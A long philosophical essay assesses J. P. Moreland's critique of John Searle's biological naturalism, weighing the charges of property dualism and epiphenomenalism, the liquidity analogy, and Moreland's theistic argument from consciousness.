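# J. P. Moreland's critique of John Searle's biological naturalism

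## Biological naturalism, and whether it is a form of dualism

Biological naturalism is a theory of how the mind relates to the brain, developed from the early 1980s onward by John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. Searle held that brain processes cause conscious states, and that these states are themselves features of the brain but do not reduce to anything else. J. P. Moreland, a philosopher at Biola University, a Christian university in California, objects that this only records which mental states go with which brain states and does not explain why they go together. He argues that theism can explain it.

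Moreland first set out the objection in *Searle's biological naturalism and the argument from consciousness* (1998), published in *Faith and Philosophy*. He reworked the article into the third chapter (pages 53 to 69) of his book *Consciousness and the Existence of God* (2008). Before turning to explanation, he claims that Searle is a dualist, despite Searle's denials, and that on Searle's view mental states cause nothing.

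Naturalism is the view that nature is all there is. Moreland uses a stricter version, on which whatever exists must resemble the entities of physics, have a place in the causal history described by physics and evolutionary biology, and be open to third-person scientific study. Many naturalists would not accept all of this, including Searle, who thinks it plainly false that all of reality is objective. Strong physicalism is the view that every thing, property, relation and law is physical, so it rules out irreducible mental properties. Property dualists think that mental properties differ in kind from physical ones, even if one brain has both. Substance dualists think that the bearer of conscious states is an immaterial self or soul.

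Moreland is himself a substance dualist, so when he calls Searle a dualist, his complaint is that a naturalist is not entitled to that view, not that the view is mistaken about the mind.

### What Searle holds

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), opens by announcing that the mind-body problem has a simple solution, one that educated people have had within reach for about a century. Neurophysiological processes cause mental phenomena, and mental phenomena are features of the brain, as much a part of natural history as digestion or cell division. Searle means "cause" literally. The causation runs from the bottom up, from small parts to the large system, in the way that the behaviour of molecules explains why ice is solid or water liquid. How neurons do it he leaves to neuroscience. (Because it is the causal powers of neurons that matter, he also allows that an artefact with equivalent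 powers could be conscious.)

For Searle, conscious states differ from digestion because they are subjective, by which he means that they exist only as somebody's experience. The statement "I now have a pain in my lower back" is objective, since a fact makes it true whatever anyone's opinion. But the pain itself has a subjective mode of existence, so nobody could transplant it into another person the way a surgeon could in principle transplant a leg.

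Searle sees no conflict between this and physics. He blames the apparent conflict on a vocabulary inherited from the seventeenth century, in which "mental" and "physical" exclude each other by definition. Materialists and dualists both accept this vocabulary. Materialists conclude that subjective states must be unreal or must turn out to be something else, while dualists conclude that something non-physical exists. Searle rejects the vocabulary and holds that a feature of the brain can be both physical and irreducibly subjective, and that consciousness is such a feature.

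### Heat and pain

Most readers have trouble with the word "irreducibly", since a feature that can't be reduced to physics seems to be one that physics leaves out. Searle's answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of reduction. In a causal reduction, the causal powers of the lower-level phenomena entirely explain the existence and causal powers of the higher-level one. In an ontological reduction, the higher-level phenomenon is nothing but the lower-level phenomena. He says consciousness is causally but not ontologically reducible to brain processes. He then has to explain why the causal reduction of consciousness does not bring an ontological one with it, as causal reductions usually have in the history of science.

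People first identified heat by how it feels. Physicists then discovered that the motion of molecules causes the feeling, along with other effects such as rises in pressure. They redefined heat as the mean kinetic energy of the molecules and reclassified the feeling as one of its effects. According to Searle, physicists discovered nothing new by redefining heat, because they already knew the facts and the reduction followed from the new definition. The feeling of warmth still exists exactly as before, under another name.

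Pain also involves two sets of facts, one about activity in the thalamus and other regions of the brain, and the other about how pain feels. One could define "pain" as the neural activity that causes the feeling, and pain would then be as reducible as heat. But the feeling would remain unreduced, and the feeling is what people want the word for. We can set aside the appearance of heat because we are interested in its underlying cause, but with pain we care about the appearance itself, so setting it aside would defeat the point of the reduction. Searle concludes that consciousness resists ontological reduction only because of how people choose to define their terms. He calls this result "trivial" and thinks it has no deep implications for the scientific picture of the world.

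Searle's argument is ingenious and right about heat, but it is less clear that it makes irreducibility harmless. By Searle's own account, the reduction of heat succeeded because physicists moved the felt warmth out of heat and into the mind. The reductions of colour and sound treated their appearances the same way. None of these reductions shows how an appearance can be a feature of matter, because each assigned the appearance to consciousness and put that question off.

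The chapter also contains a tension. Searle calls the irreducibility of consciousness a trivial consequence of our definitions, but a few pages earlier he endorses an argument he finds in Thomas Nagel, Saul Kripke and Frank Jackson, and calls it decisive. According to this argument, a complete third-person description of the neurons would omit the first-person character of pain, "simply because the first-person features are different from the third-person features". He insists that this is a point about what exists and only derivatively about what anyone knows. A difference between features of the world is not a product of our definitions. Searle can reply that the definitions explain only why the *standard pattern* of reduction fails, and he leaves open that some future conception of reduction might succeed. His critics nevertheless focus on the difference in features.

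### The charge of property dualism

Moreland argues that Searle describes neurophysiological and mental states just as a property dualist would, as having two different types of property, so Searle must show why the name does not fit. Moreland finds two attempts to do so. The first is the claim that a property dualist must accept all of Descartes's metaphysics. This is false, as Moreland points out. Thomas Aquinas held a kind of dualism well before Descartes, and Richard Swinburne defends a broadly Cartesian dualism without the rest of Descartes's system. The second is Searle's complaint about vocabulary. Moreland answers that Searle has merely replaced one dichotomy with another, between ordinary neurophysiological properties and emergent biological ones.

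That second answer needs more argument. Biologists distinguish digestion from photosynthesis without becoming dualists about them, and features can differ without being different *kinds* of feature. Moreland gets support from Searle's own statement that conscious states are the only natural phenomena with subjectivity, since digestion has no comparable feature.

Searle answered the charge at length in a 2002 paper, four years after Moreland's article. He later reprinted it as *Why I am not a property dualist* (2008), and an authorised Portuguese translation appeared as *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades* (2014). The paper contains a better defence than the two Moreland discusses. Searle agrees with the property dualist that consciousness is ontologically irreducible, but denies that it is therefore something over and above its neural basis. He argues that the word "consciousness"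 names a state that the system of neurons can be in, as solidity is a state that water can be in, rather than a separate phenomenon that the brain gives off.

Searle adds that there is no fixed number of basic categories, since people sort the world according to their interests. He thinks there is no interesting answer to whether election results in Florida or points scored in a football game are mental or physical, and he says the same about the demand to classify consciousness as one or the other. In an addendum, he directs the charge of dualism at people who picture consciousness as arising from the brain and sitting on top of it, like frosting on a cake. He argues that they treat consciousness as a separate thing rather than a property, so their property dualism is on its way to becoming substance dualism.

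Few of Searle's critics have accepted this. Feser (2009), in *Searle and property dualism*, finds that Searle's positive views, once he works them out, resemble property dualism more than any other version of dualism. Jaegwon Kim, himself a critic of dualism, had reached the same conclusion in a 1995 paper on mental causation in Searle, available in Portuguese as *Causação Mental no “Naturalismo Biológico” de Searle* (2014). Kim observes that hardly anyone would object to calling mental properties "physical" if that only means that they are higher-level features of the brain. The remaining question is whether they reduce to lower-level properties. Searle emphatically denies that they do, and in Kim's view that denial is what defines property dualism.

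Whether Searle is a property dualist depends on the definition. If property dualism is the view that mental properties are of a different kind from all the brain's other properties, he holds it, and calling both kinds "physical" does not change that. He explicitly rejects the stronger view that mental properties are also something additional to the workings of the neurons. Whether he is entitled to reject it depends on what he can say about mental causation.

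### The charge of epiphenomenalism

Searle rejects epiphenomenalism, the view that physical states cause mental states, which themselves cause nothing. He maintains that desires cause people to act, and he suggests that evolution favoured consciousness because it makes behaviour more flexible and creative. His evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's patients, who had minor epileptic seizures in the middle of routine tasks. One of them would keep driving during a seizure with no consciousness at all, and might find out later that he had run a red light. This evidence is suggestive, but an epiphenomenalist can accept all of it, because a seizure changes the neurons as well as the experience.

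Moreland offers three grounds for calling Searle an epiphenomenalist in spite of himself. They all need checking against Searle's text.

Moreland's first ground is that Searle takes naturalism to rule out causation from the macro-level to the micro-level, so that nothing as large as a conscious state could act on a neuron. He supports this with remarks by Kim and David Papineau, who do think naturalists should say something like this. Searle is less definite. In his passage on levels of explanation, he describes macro-to-macro explanation (the water boils because someone put the pot on the stove) and micro-to-macro explanation (it boils because of what its molecules are doing), and he mentions micro-to-micro explanation. He leaves out macro-to-micro explanation, but says expressly that the list is not meant to be complete. The omission is awkward, as Kim also noticed, because Searle believes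 that decisions move arms, but it does not show that he rules out macro-to-micro causation.

Moreland next appeals to a distinction between two sorts of emergence. He reports that features Searle calls "emergent1" exercise no independent causality, while "emergent2" features do, and that Searle puts consciousness in the first group. Moreland says it is then hard to see how conscious states could have any effects. But for Searle, a feature is emergent1 if the causal interactions of a system's parts explain it, and emergent2 if it also has causal powers that those interactions *cannot* explain. An emergent1 feature can therefore have causal powers, provided the parts' interactions explain them. Solidity, one of Searle's examples, enables an object to keep other things out. Moreland's paraphrase treats a lack of "independent" causal powers, meaning powers the parts do not explain, as a lack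 of any causal powers.

The remaining ground is causal reduction, and much the same reply applies. Moreland writes that in such a reduction the powers of the base explain the existence and the "powers" of what is reduced. His argument depends on the quotation marks around the second "powers", which imply that those powers are not real. But Searle defines causal reduction as a relation between things that can have causal powers, and explaining a power does not eliminate it.

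Searle's favourite illustration is the piston in a car engine. Its solidity has no causal powers beyond those of its molecules, but nobody calls the solidity epiphenomenal. In the 2002 paper, Searle suggests that anyone tempted to do so should try making a piston out of butter, which would not be solid enough to work.

So the three grounds, as Moreland states them, do not establish epiphenomenalism. They would with the added premise that when the neurons fully account for an effect, a conscious state *distinct from* the neural activity contributes nothing to it. Moreland does not argue for this premise, but Kim does.

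### Kim's argument and the piston

Kim begins with one mental event causing another. Vicari, in *Beyond Conceptual Dualism*, a book-length defence of Searle, gives a handy example, a headache that causes a desire for aspirin. With that example filled in, the argument runs:

1. The headache causes the desire.
2. On Searle's view, some neural event also causes the desire, and is sufficient for it.
3. The headache is not identical with that neural event, nor reducible to it.
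4. So the desire has two distinct sufficient causes.

The same problem arises whenever one mental event causes another. Each effect would have one more cause than it needs, like the death of a man hit by two bullets at once, and it is unclear what the mental cause contributes. The problem is worse when the effect is bodily. If a decision raises an arm, then either the account of neurons, transmitters and muscles was incomplete, and biologists must add irreducibly mental causes to it, or the account was complete and the decision played no part in raising the arm.

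Searle replied to his critics in the same issue of the journal with *Consciousness, the brain and the connection principle* (1995). In the 2002 paper he says that the dilemma does not arise for him. He holds that the universe is causally closed, and he accepts calling it "physical" as long as this does not mean "as opposed to mental". He adds that if one engineer explains an effect by the solidity of the piston and another by its molecules, nobody thinks the effect has two competing causes, because the engineers are describing one system at two levels. Vicari defends him along similar lines, tracing the puzzle to the unjustified assumption that mental and physical are mutually exclusive categories.

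The point about vocabulary does not affect Kim's argument, however. Its four steps require only that the headache be a different event from the neural one, not that it be non-physical. A person could call both events "biological" and still end up with two sufficient causes.

The piston example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that explained powers are unreal. But the easiest explanation of why solidity and the molecules do not compete as causes is that solidity just *is* the vibration of molecules in a lattice, so there is only one cause. Searle accepts that reduction for solidity but rejects it for consciousness, so the comparison fails where he needs it. Critics have repeatedly raised this problem. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) contrasts his model of solidity with his claim that consciousness is irreducible. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle’s Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance)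 Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, concludes that, apart from an irreducible self that Searle admitted in later works, Searle's doctrine does not differ substantially from epiphenomenalist property dualism.

Searle might be able to avoid this problem by saying that neural activity *constitutes* a conscious state, as bricks constitute a wall, without the two being strictly identical. When a wall stops a car, the wall and its bricks are not competing causes. His description of consciousness as a state that the brain is in suggests this view. But in 1992 he had considered the constitutive relation and set it aside, because he held that neural phenomena cause mental ones and do not constitute them as good-making features constitute goodness. Kim finds this choice puzzling. Causes ordinarily precede their effects and work through some mechanism, and someone can intervene to block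 the effect. None of this makes sense for the relation between a system's small-scale and large-scale properties.

On the evidence of these texts, Moreland is right that Searle is a property dualist in the ordinary sense of the term, but Moreland has not shown that Searle is an epiphenomenalist. Kim shows that Searle has no account of how consciousness could do things, as Searle asserts it does, as long as he insists both that neurons cause it and that it is irreducible to them. This conclusion is weaker than the charge of epiphenomenalism, but it still damages Searle's position.

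## Correlation, necessity and the comparison with liquidity

Even if Searle is right that neurons cause conscious states, one can still ask why a particular pattern of firing causes pain rather than an itch or no feeling at all. Searle usually answers by comparing consciousness with the liquidity of water, which nobody finds mysterious. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objects that the two cases differ in the relevant respect, and Moreland builds on this objection.

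### Water and pain

At room temperature, water molecules attract one another strongly enough to stay together but too weakly to stay in fixed positions, so they slide past each other. Anything whose parts slide like this will run out of a tipped glass and spread into a puddle, which is what people mean when they call water liquid. Someone who understands this cannot coherently imagine the molecules behaving this way while the water stays rigid.

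Suppose a neuroscientist has a complete account of what happens when someone burns a hand: which receptors fire, how the signals reach the brain, and which muscles pull the hand away. From this account she could derive the withdrawal, the cry, and the person's later caution around stoves, but not that the burn hurts. It seems possible to imagine the same events without any pain. She knows from people's reports that pain accompanies the firing, and she has to add this to her account as a further fact.

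According to Searle, Nagel argues that scientific explanations show that an effect is necessary, and that if it is necessary, its absence is inconceivable. Since we can always conceive of the neurons firing without the pain, Nagel concludes that we have no explanation of the pain and that getting one would take a major overhaul of our concepts.

William Robinson (2004), in *Searle and Subjectivity*, leaves open whether this is really Nagel's argument, and draws from it only the more modest conclusion that we have no reason to believe that pain is related to neural events as liquidity is related to molecules. The comparison might still be correct, but Searle asserts that it is, and without it he has no account of how pains are related to the rest of the material world. Dallas Willard makes a similar complaint in *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, where he says that there is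 a good explanation of how molecules produce liquidity, but only crude correlations and no explanation for the brain.

In a 1993 review of Searle's book for The New York Review of Books, Nagel calls the relation between liquidity and molecules "transparent" and expects nothing comparable for neurons. Yet he also thinks it evident that conscious states are *necessary* consequences of neural activity. He objects that we cannot understand this necessity. Moreland needs the stronger claim that the pairing of brain states with experiences could have been different, which does not follow from anything Nagel says in the review.

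### Is "contingent correlation" a fair label?

Moreland's chapter on Searle has the title "John Searle and contingent correlation". A contingent correlation is a regular pairing that could have been otherwise. Moreland acknowledges that Searle wants more than this: researchers should also show that changing the brain state changes the mental state, and they should find the mechanism. He gives three reasons for using the label anyway:

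- Searle treats correlations as enough to establish that biological naturalism is better than its rivals.
- Searle allows that a causal explanation of consciousness may be beyond human abilities in principle, and thinks biological naturalism would survive this.
- Searle argues that a naturalist does not have to show that a mental state *must* occur, given a certain brain state.

These reasons support the word "correlation" better than the word "contingent". Searle says that physical causes "necessitate" pain, and that knowledge of lawlike causal relations would provide all the causal necessity we need. In his example, anyone who knows that cocaine stops certain receptors from reabsorbing a neurotransmitter can infer that a larger dose will have a larger effect. Searle rejects the demand that we be able to *see* the necessity, as we can with water, but one can reject that demand without believing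 that the relation is contingent.

The label does fit in one sense, though. Searle endorses Kripke's argument that pain cannot be identical with the firing of neurons, because an identity would hold necessarily and the link between pain and neural firing does not. If so, either could in principle occur without the other, even if the laws of nature ensure that this never happens. But many philosophers would say the same about causes and effects in general, since the laws of nature could have been different. In this sense, contingency is not a special defect of the relation between mind and brain.

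### The inverse square law

Searle denies that every scientific explanation has the necessity that Nagel finds in the case of water. His example is the inverse square law, according to which the gravitational attraction between two bodies falls off with the square of the distance between them. He counts it as an account of gravity, although it does not show why bodies have to attract one another.

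Moreland replies that the law only describes what happens. He points out that Newton kept the description separate from the explanation, which Newton sought in the activity of the Spirit of God. Without claiming that Newton was right, Moreland argues that nobody could refute this explanation by citing the law. He adds that even if a law explains the events that fall under it, it does not explain why things must happen as they do, which is the question the theist tries to answer.

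I think "only describes" is too strong. An astronomer can derive the shape of a planet's orbit from the inverse square law and the laws of motion, and that derivation is a good explanation of the orbit, though not of the law. Laws that connect brain states with experiences could likewise explain why a patient is in pain today and was not yesterday, without explaining why those laws hold. So Searle has a good counterexample to the principle that explanation always requires necessity.

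But the counterexample of gravity works against Searle's aim of making consciousness as unremarkable as liquidity. Newtonian physicists could take gravitational attraction as basic, whereas nobody needs a basic law of liquidity. Robinson observes that if the relation between mind and body is really like the attraction between bodies, we will have to add it to the four recognised physical forces. That would concede more to the dualist than Robinson's own argument requires.

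### The medieval observer

Searle also suspects that the water case seems necessary to us only because we find the explanation convincing. Someone in antiquity or the Middle Ages might have heard the molecular account and seen no necessity in it. Life seemed mysterious before molecular biology, as did electromagnetism before Maxwell's equations. Searle expects that if we fully understood the brain, it would seem obvious that a brain in a certain state had to be conscious. He thinks we already reason this way in crude cases. If we see a man screaming with his foot caught in a punch press, we find it inconceivable that he is not in terrible pain.

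The punch press example does not help because, as Robinson points out, the argument concerns how pain could arise from neural events, and being certain that the man is in pain does not explain this. People were just as certain about such cases before anyone had heard of neurons.

Moreland's answer to the medieval example is better. He grants that people can be wrong about what is conceivable, but denies that this makes conceivability a bad test in every case, so we have to look at each one. If medieval observers had known the atomic theory, they would have had the same intuitions as we do. In the case of pain, he says, we fail to find a necessary connection because of what we *do* know about mental and physical states. More research would only give us "a more detailed dictionary" of correlations, and we could still ask why each new one holds.

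Moreland is right that finding more correlations between brain states and experiences does not explain them. If researchers learn that one group of cells goes with burning pain and another with throbbing pain, they have two things to explain where they previously had one. However, Moreland assumes that future research can only add more correlations. Maxwell's equations describe a field from which the known correlations between currents and magnets follow, and Moreland has not ruled out a theory that would account for the correlations between brain states and experiences in a similar way.

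This does little to support Searle, because a theory with new basic concepts is what Nagel thought we would need. Searle concludes that Nagel has not shown the problem to be insoluble even within our current concepts. Searle also offers only a prediction about what a full understanding of the brain would make obvious, and Robinson reasonably calls it question-begging.

### Picturing consciousness

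In his remaining reply, Searle grants Nagel's point for the sake of argument but denies that anything follows about how the world works. He argues that we can picture both molecules and liquid water from the outside, but not consciousness, because any picturing we do is already part of our consciousness. So we could not picture a necessary connection between neurons and pain even if there were one. Searle suggests that if solidity were conscious, it would find it mysterious that vibrating molecules caused it, but they would still cause it. A God or a machine able to detect causal necessity directly would notice no difference between the case of water and the case of pain.

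Moreland finds this "egregiously" false. He says that he is not tempted to picture consciousness, and that other naturalists have located the real difficulty elsewhere. The Australian materialist D. M. Armstrong could accept that a complex nervous system develops new properties, but not that it creates something of a quite different nature "out of no materials". Moreland concludes that Searle has mistaken a problem about what exists for one about what we can imagine.

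This is not much of an argument against Searle, who would deny that the brain creates a separate thing, and who can explain Armstrong's reaction as another result of trying to picture consciousness. Robinson answers more carefully. He takes Searle to assume that we can understand a necessary connection between two things only if we can *observe* both. But nobody observes water molecules in the relevant way, and physicists explain the behaviour of protons by appealing to quarks, though they observe neither. We need knowledge of both things. In the case of water, the important knowledge is that something tends to flow if its parts hardly resist moving past one another, and this knowledge is not visual. We also know what pain is, and we know quite a lot about neural events, but we cannot give even a fanciful account of how the one necessitates the other.

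Searle could reply that we know pain directly and neurons only indirectly. Robinson answers that we have no independent reason to think this difference prevents understanding.

Searle is still right that a necessary connection could exist even if we can't see it. Nagel agrees, even about why we can't see it, but concludes that we don't really understand the claim that mental states are states of the brain. So the picturing reply protects biological naturalism from refutation, but it doesn't explain consciousness or give us a reason to think that pain is like liquidity.

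Colin McGinn, another naturalist, goes further than Nagel and argues that humans can never discover the "link" between consciousness and the brain, a pessimism Nagel calls premature. Searle answers that McGinn wrongly treats consciousness as a kind of stuff that we inspect by introspection, and that there is no link between consciousness and the brain, just as there is none between liquidity and H2O molecules. Moreland replies that property dualists do not think of consciousness as stuff, and that introspection can be one mental state directed at another. More importantly, he argues that liquidity needs no link because it *consists* in what the molecules do, whereas Searle says that neurons *cause* consciousness, and a cause has a link to its effect.

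### Structural and emergent properties

Moreland distinguishes structural from emergent properties. A structural property is the arrangement and behaviour of a thing's parts. An emergent property, for Moreland, is a simple new property of the whole that is not made up of the parts and their relations. Searle's "emergent1" is looser, so liquidity is emergent in his sense but structural in Moreland's. Searle can correctly call both consciousness and liquidity emergent in his sense, but that leaves open whether consciousness is emergent in Moreland's.

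Graham Oppy, a naturalist philosopher at Monash University, objects to Moreland's definitions of these terms. In *Consciousness, Theism and Naturalism* (2013), he argues that it is a category mistake to say that objects and events compose a property. Protons are constituents of a molecule but not of its chemical properties. The objection seems correct, but Moreland can restate the distinction without the mistake by saying that for water to be liquid is just for its molecules to move in certain ways, whereas on Searle's view being in pain is not just neurons firing.

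Searle might say that liquidity is more than the motion of molecules, since water also feels wet. Moreland replies that if liquidity is the felt wetness, or heat is the felt warmth, then how these qualities could arise from molecules is just as puzzling as how pain could arise from neurons.

Moreland suggests that people first assigned felt qualities to the mind to avoid this puzzle. He draws on the historian John Yolton's work on debates about materialism in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. Materialists argued that minds can arise in matter, since light and heat do so despite being very unlike it. Ralph Cudworth and other opponents replied that light and heat, as we experience them, exist only in minds. Whether or not this was the main historical motive, Searle can't use felt warmth as an example of unproblematic emergence, because felt warmth is itself a conscious state.

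Another of Searle's favourite comparisons is with digestion. Moreland says that mental states differ from everything else in nature far more than digestion does. He also notes that naturalists have spent decades trying to reduce or eliminate mental states but have felt no need to do this with digestion. The analogy weakens only "to the degree" that mental states are radically different. Moreland admits that his response requires weighing the difference between acceptable and unacceptable cases of emergence, and he offers no scale for doing so.

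I doubt that Moreland needs to weigh anything here, because digestion is structural, as liquidity is. Digestion is organs and enzymes breaking food down and the body absorbing the results, and anyone who has described all of this has described digestion. The admission would matter more if some natural properties were neither structural nor mental, and Oppy thinks that chemistry might supply some.

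### Chemistry

Oppy (2011), in *Critical notice of J.P. Moreland's Consciousness and the Existence of God*, doubts that consciousness emerging from matter is any more mysterious than water's properties emerging from those of hydrogen and oxygen. He asks why chemistry would not also call for a theistic explanation if, as Moreland thinks, consciousness does.

The comparison has a long history. Evolving Thoughts' *Reduction and surprisal, or, why water is wet* (2011) recounts that John Stuart Mill wrote that water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and concluded that chemistry is not a deductive science. Mill influenced the British emergentists. *Brute Facts about Emergence* (2018) says they held that the laws of chemistry cannot be reduced to or predicted from those of physics. C. D. Broad gave the most developed version of this view in 1925. By his test, which the Stanford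 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes, a whole has emergent properties if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes.

Moreland (2011), in *Oppy on the Argument from Consciousness*, gives three replies. He doubts that there are any emergent chemical properties, and thinks that they are all either sums of microphysical features or structural. If there are some after all, he sees no reason why a theist could not argue from them to God as well. And if that argument fails, he thinks consciousness still favours theism, because a conscious being is fundamental to theism and chemical properties are not. (This last reply depends on his views about how to compare theories, which are a separate matter.)

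The first reply is the strongest. Quantum mechanics has given physicists an account of chemical bonds that the early emergentists lacked, which makes it much harder to believe that the properties of water are simple additions to physics. But the same history should make Moreland more cautious about his second reply. If a theist had argued from chemistry to God in Mill's time, the argument would have rested on people's inability to deduce chemical properties, and that inability turned out to be temporary.

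Moreland's illustration for the second reply is also poor. He claims that the connection between an emergent property and its base is contingent, and asks us to imagine colours and similar qualities inverted while their physical basis stays the same. This is easy to imagine, but colours as experienced are not chemical properties. It is much harder to imagine salt failing to dissolve in water while all the forces between the particles and all their movements stay the same.

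Oppy's challenge works best for someone who shares his view of experience. He holds that having an experience just is undergoing certain natural processes, mostly neural ones, and he doubts that experiences involve simple extra qualities. On that view, consciousness could turn out to reduce to physical processes, as chemistry did. Searle cannot say this, because he denies that pain reduces to neural activity.

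### What liquidity shows about necessity

Nagel, Searle and Moreland all treat the water case as one in which we can see a cause necessitating its effect, but it is not clear that we can.

Water molecules slide past one another at room temperature because of the forces between them and the energy of their motion. Physicists had to discover the laws governing these forces by experiment, and we can conceive of the laws being different, just as we can with gravity. But there is almost nothing to explain about why water is liquid when its molecules slide past one another, because that is what it is for water to be liquid. The connection is therefore necessary without any causal law, and we cannot conceive of the molecules behaving this way without the water being liquid.

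Under Moreland's requirement of causal necessitation, an explanation has to show why an effect *must* occur given its cause. If that means the effect's absence must be inconceivable, then ordinary physical explanations don't meet the requirement either. We can conceive of one billiard ball striking another and the second ball staying where it is. So Moreland cannot object to Searle merely because we can conceive of neurons firing without pain.

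Searle is worse off, however, because his best comparison, between consciousness and liquidity, fails. In a talk that The Singju Post transcribed, he says that liquidity is not "an extra juice" that the molecules squirt out, but a condition that the system is in. This is true because liquidity is nothing more than how the molecules behave. But Searle does not accept the same reduction for consciousness, which is also why the comparison with the solid piston fails.

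Some philosophers think even the water case is less transparent than this. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson have argued that an ideal reasoner who had the concept of water and knew all the microphysical facts could work out the facts about water without further evidence. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny this. Polger, in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, sides with Block and Stalnaker and argues that physicalists do not need such derivations. He also points out that nobody has given a complete reduction of water to H2O.

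If Polger is right, failing to derive pain from neurons does not by itself show that pain is less physical than water. This helps a physicalist who identifies pain with a brain process on empirical grounds, but not Searle, who rejects that identification. Liquidity is also an easier case than water, because we only have to explain how something moves, not settle which substance the word "water" picks out.

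Moreland's objection therefore still applies in a different form. The physical laws that govern molecules are enough to account for liquidity, but on Searle's view, accounting for consciousness requires both the laws that govern the firing of neurons and further laws that link particular experiences to particular brain states.

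## Brute facts and the theistic explanation

Searle could answer that the laws linking experiences to brain states are brute facts, meaning facts that have no explanation. Every theory leaves something unexplained, and nobody faults a physicist for being unable to explain a fundamental law. Moreland thinks that Searle is not entitled to this answer, because theists have an explanation for the laws.

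### When a basic fact is ad hoc

Moreland accepts that what is basic in one theory may need explaining in another. Aristotelians had to explain why a body keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line, whereas Newtonians take such motion as basic. Moreland uses what he calls naturalness to decide when a theorist may treat something as basic. An entity is natural for a theory if it is one of the theory's core entities, or if it relevantly resembles the core entities in the same category (such as property, cause or event). If an entity is natural for only one of two competing theories, and defenders of the other simply treat it as basic too, Moreland says the move is ad hoc and begs the question against their rivals.

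In theism, the fundamental being is a conscious mind that acts on matter, so consciousness and its causal ties to matter fit naturally into that view. The core entities in Moreland's strict version of naturalism are those of physics, and pain does not resemble any of them.

Moreland quotes two naturalists in support. Terence Horgan says that on any view worth calling "materialism" or "naturalism", there must be an explanation of how higher-level facts depend on physical ones. Armstrong conceded that naturalism might be refuted if the ultimate principles of reality turned out to involve purposes or anything else mental. Moreland takes this to cover mental entities and their correlations with brain states in general. Armstrong was talking only about ultimate principles, but his concession still applies to Searle if Searle treats the laws about pain as basic. Even then, it would show only that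 Searle and Armstrong disagree about what a naturalist can believe, not that Searle is wrong.

Moreland also borrows Swinburne's test for distinguishing a law of nature from an accidental regularity. A law fits naturally into a theory that is simple, explains a great deal, and agrees with what is known in neighbouring sciences. Since Searle admits that nothing else in nature is subjective, Moreland concludes that correlations between neurons and experiences do not fit with anything a naturalist already believes, and that Searle therefore cannot tell whether they are laws or accidents.

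This is hard to accept. Anaesthetists remove and restore consciousness by changing brain activity, and they can predict the effect of a larger dose. Accidental regularities do not support predictions like that. Moreland himself calls the correlations "law-like" when he argues that God explains them.

Kim, whom Moreland quotes, has a better objection. We expect fundamental laws to be reasonably simple, but a law linking an experience to a brain state would have to involve tens of thousands of cells and billions of molecules. A law that complicated seems to follow from something simpler. Searle can hope that neuroscientists will find it, but then he is no longer treating the correlations as basic.

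### How much naturalism includes

Whether consciousness is foreign to naturalism depends on how naturalism is defined. In *Consciousness, Theism and Naturalism*, Oppy defines it as the single claim that there are no supernatural causes. A naturalist in this sense need not believe that science is the only source of knowledge or that everything real resembles the entities of physics. Oppy adds that only arguments can beg the question, so merely holding a theory that includes consciousness does not. He agrees that being ad hoc counts against a theory, but as one consideration among several.

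Moreland replies that most naturalists in the philosophy of mind have been strict physicalists. He quotes J. J. C. Smart, a founder of modern physicalism, who could not believe that physics would explain everything except sensations. This is good evidence of which views naturalists have found acceptable, but it doesn't show that naturalists who aren't strict physicalists are inconsistent. Moreland's dispute with Timothy O'Connor, who defends an emergent view of persons, was similar. Johnson (2014, *In Defense of Emergent Individuals*) answers that if naturalism has to be as strict as Moreland says, defenders of the emergent view never wanted to be naturalists.

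Searle is less free than Oppy to appeal to brute facts. He says it is an obvious fact of physics that the world consists entirely of particles in fields of force. Moreland rightly points out that the word "entirely" makes this a philosophical claim. The claim is also open to the objection that pain, as Searle describes it, is neither a particle nor a field of force.

The test of naturalness can also be applied to theism. Matter fits naturally into naturalism but does not much resemble an immaterial God, so a theist's belief in matter seems ad hoc too. The theist can fairly reply that God created matter, but this reply appeals to explanation rather than resemblance. Moreland's case against Searle therefore depends on whether God really explains the correlations.

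### The nine steps

Moreland calls his case the argument from consciousness. Its deductive version runs as follows:

1. There are mental events, and they are not physical.
2. Mental events of particular kinds regularly accompany physical events of particular kinds.
3. Something explains these correlations.
4. Explaining something by what a person does is different from explaining it by natural science.
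5. Any explanation of the correlations must be of one sort or the other.
6. Natural science does not explain them.
7. So what a person does explains them.
8. If a person explains them, that person is God.
9. So God explains them.

Moreland takes step 1 for granted because the naturalists he is answering accept irreducible mental events. Searle would object to "not physical", but the argument requires only irreducibility. Moreland defends steps 5 and 8 as covering the live options, not every possible one. He leaves the dispute with panpsychists, who think mind is present in all matter, for a later chapter. He also says doubts about how many gods there are would help Searle little.

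Moreland uses Searle to test the remaining steps, 3 and 6. Step 6 would be false if Searle's correlations were scientific explanations, but they leave the laws themselves unexplained, so they do not refute the step as Moreland intends it. Step 3 is false if the laws are brute facts. Moreland replies that calling them brute is ad hoc when theism is available as a rival explanation.

This is an odd way to support step 3, because the reason given for believing that the correlations have an explanation is that theists have one. The argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that God explains the correlations, and this gives them no reason to accept the step. Kim's point about complexity would give the step some independent support, but it makes an explanation likely rather than certain.

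### Explanation by an intention

A personal explanation cites an agent, the agent's intention, and the agent's power to act. In Moreland's example, a man called Wesson moves his finger. We can explain the movement without mentioning nerves or muscles, by saying that Wesson intended it and exercised his power to bring it about. If he moved his finger to fire a gun and fired the gun to kill Smith, we can explain Smith's death in the same way by adding this plan.

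In the same way, Moreland says, we can explain the correlations by citing God, God's intention to create persons whose mental states are regularly correlated with their environment, and God's power to do so. In his rejoinder to Oppy, Moreland adds that such an explanation need not say *how* God did it, because God's act was basic, meaning that God did not perform it by doing something else.

Explaining an event by an agent's intention, without giving a mechanism, is legitimate and common. But we usually know beforehand that the agent exists and roughly what the agent can do, and we can often check the intention against the agent's other behaviour. God's existence, God's powers and whether we can check God's intentions in this way are all disputed.

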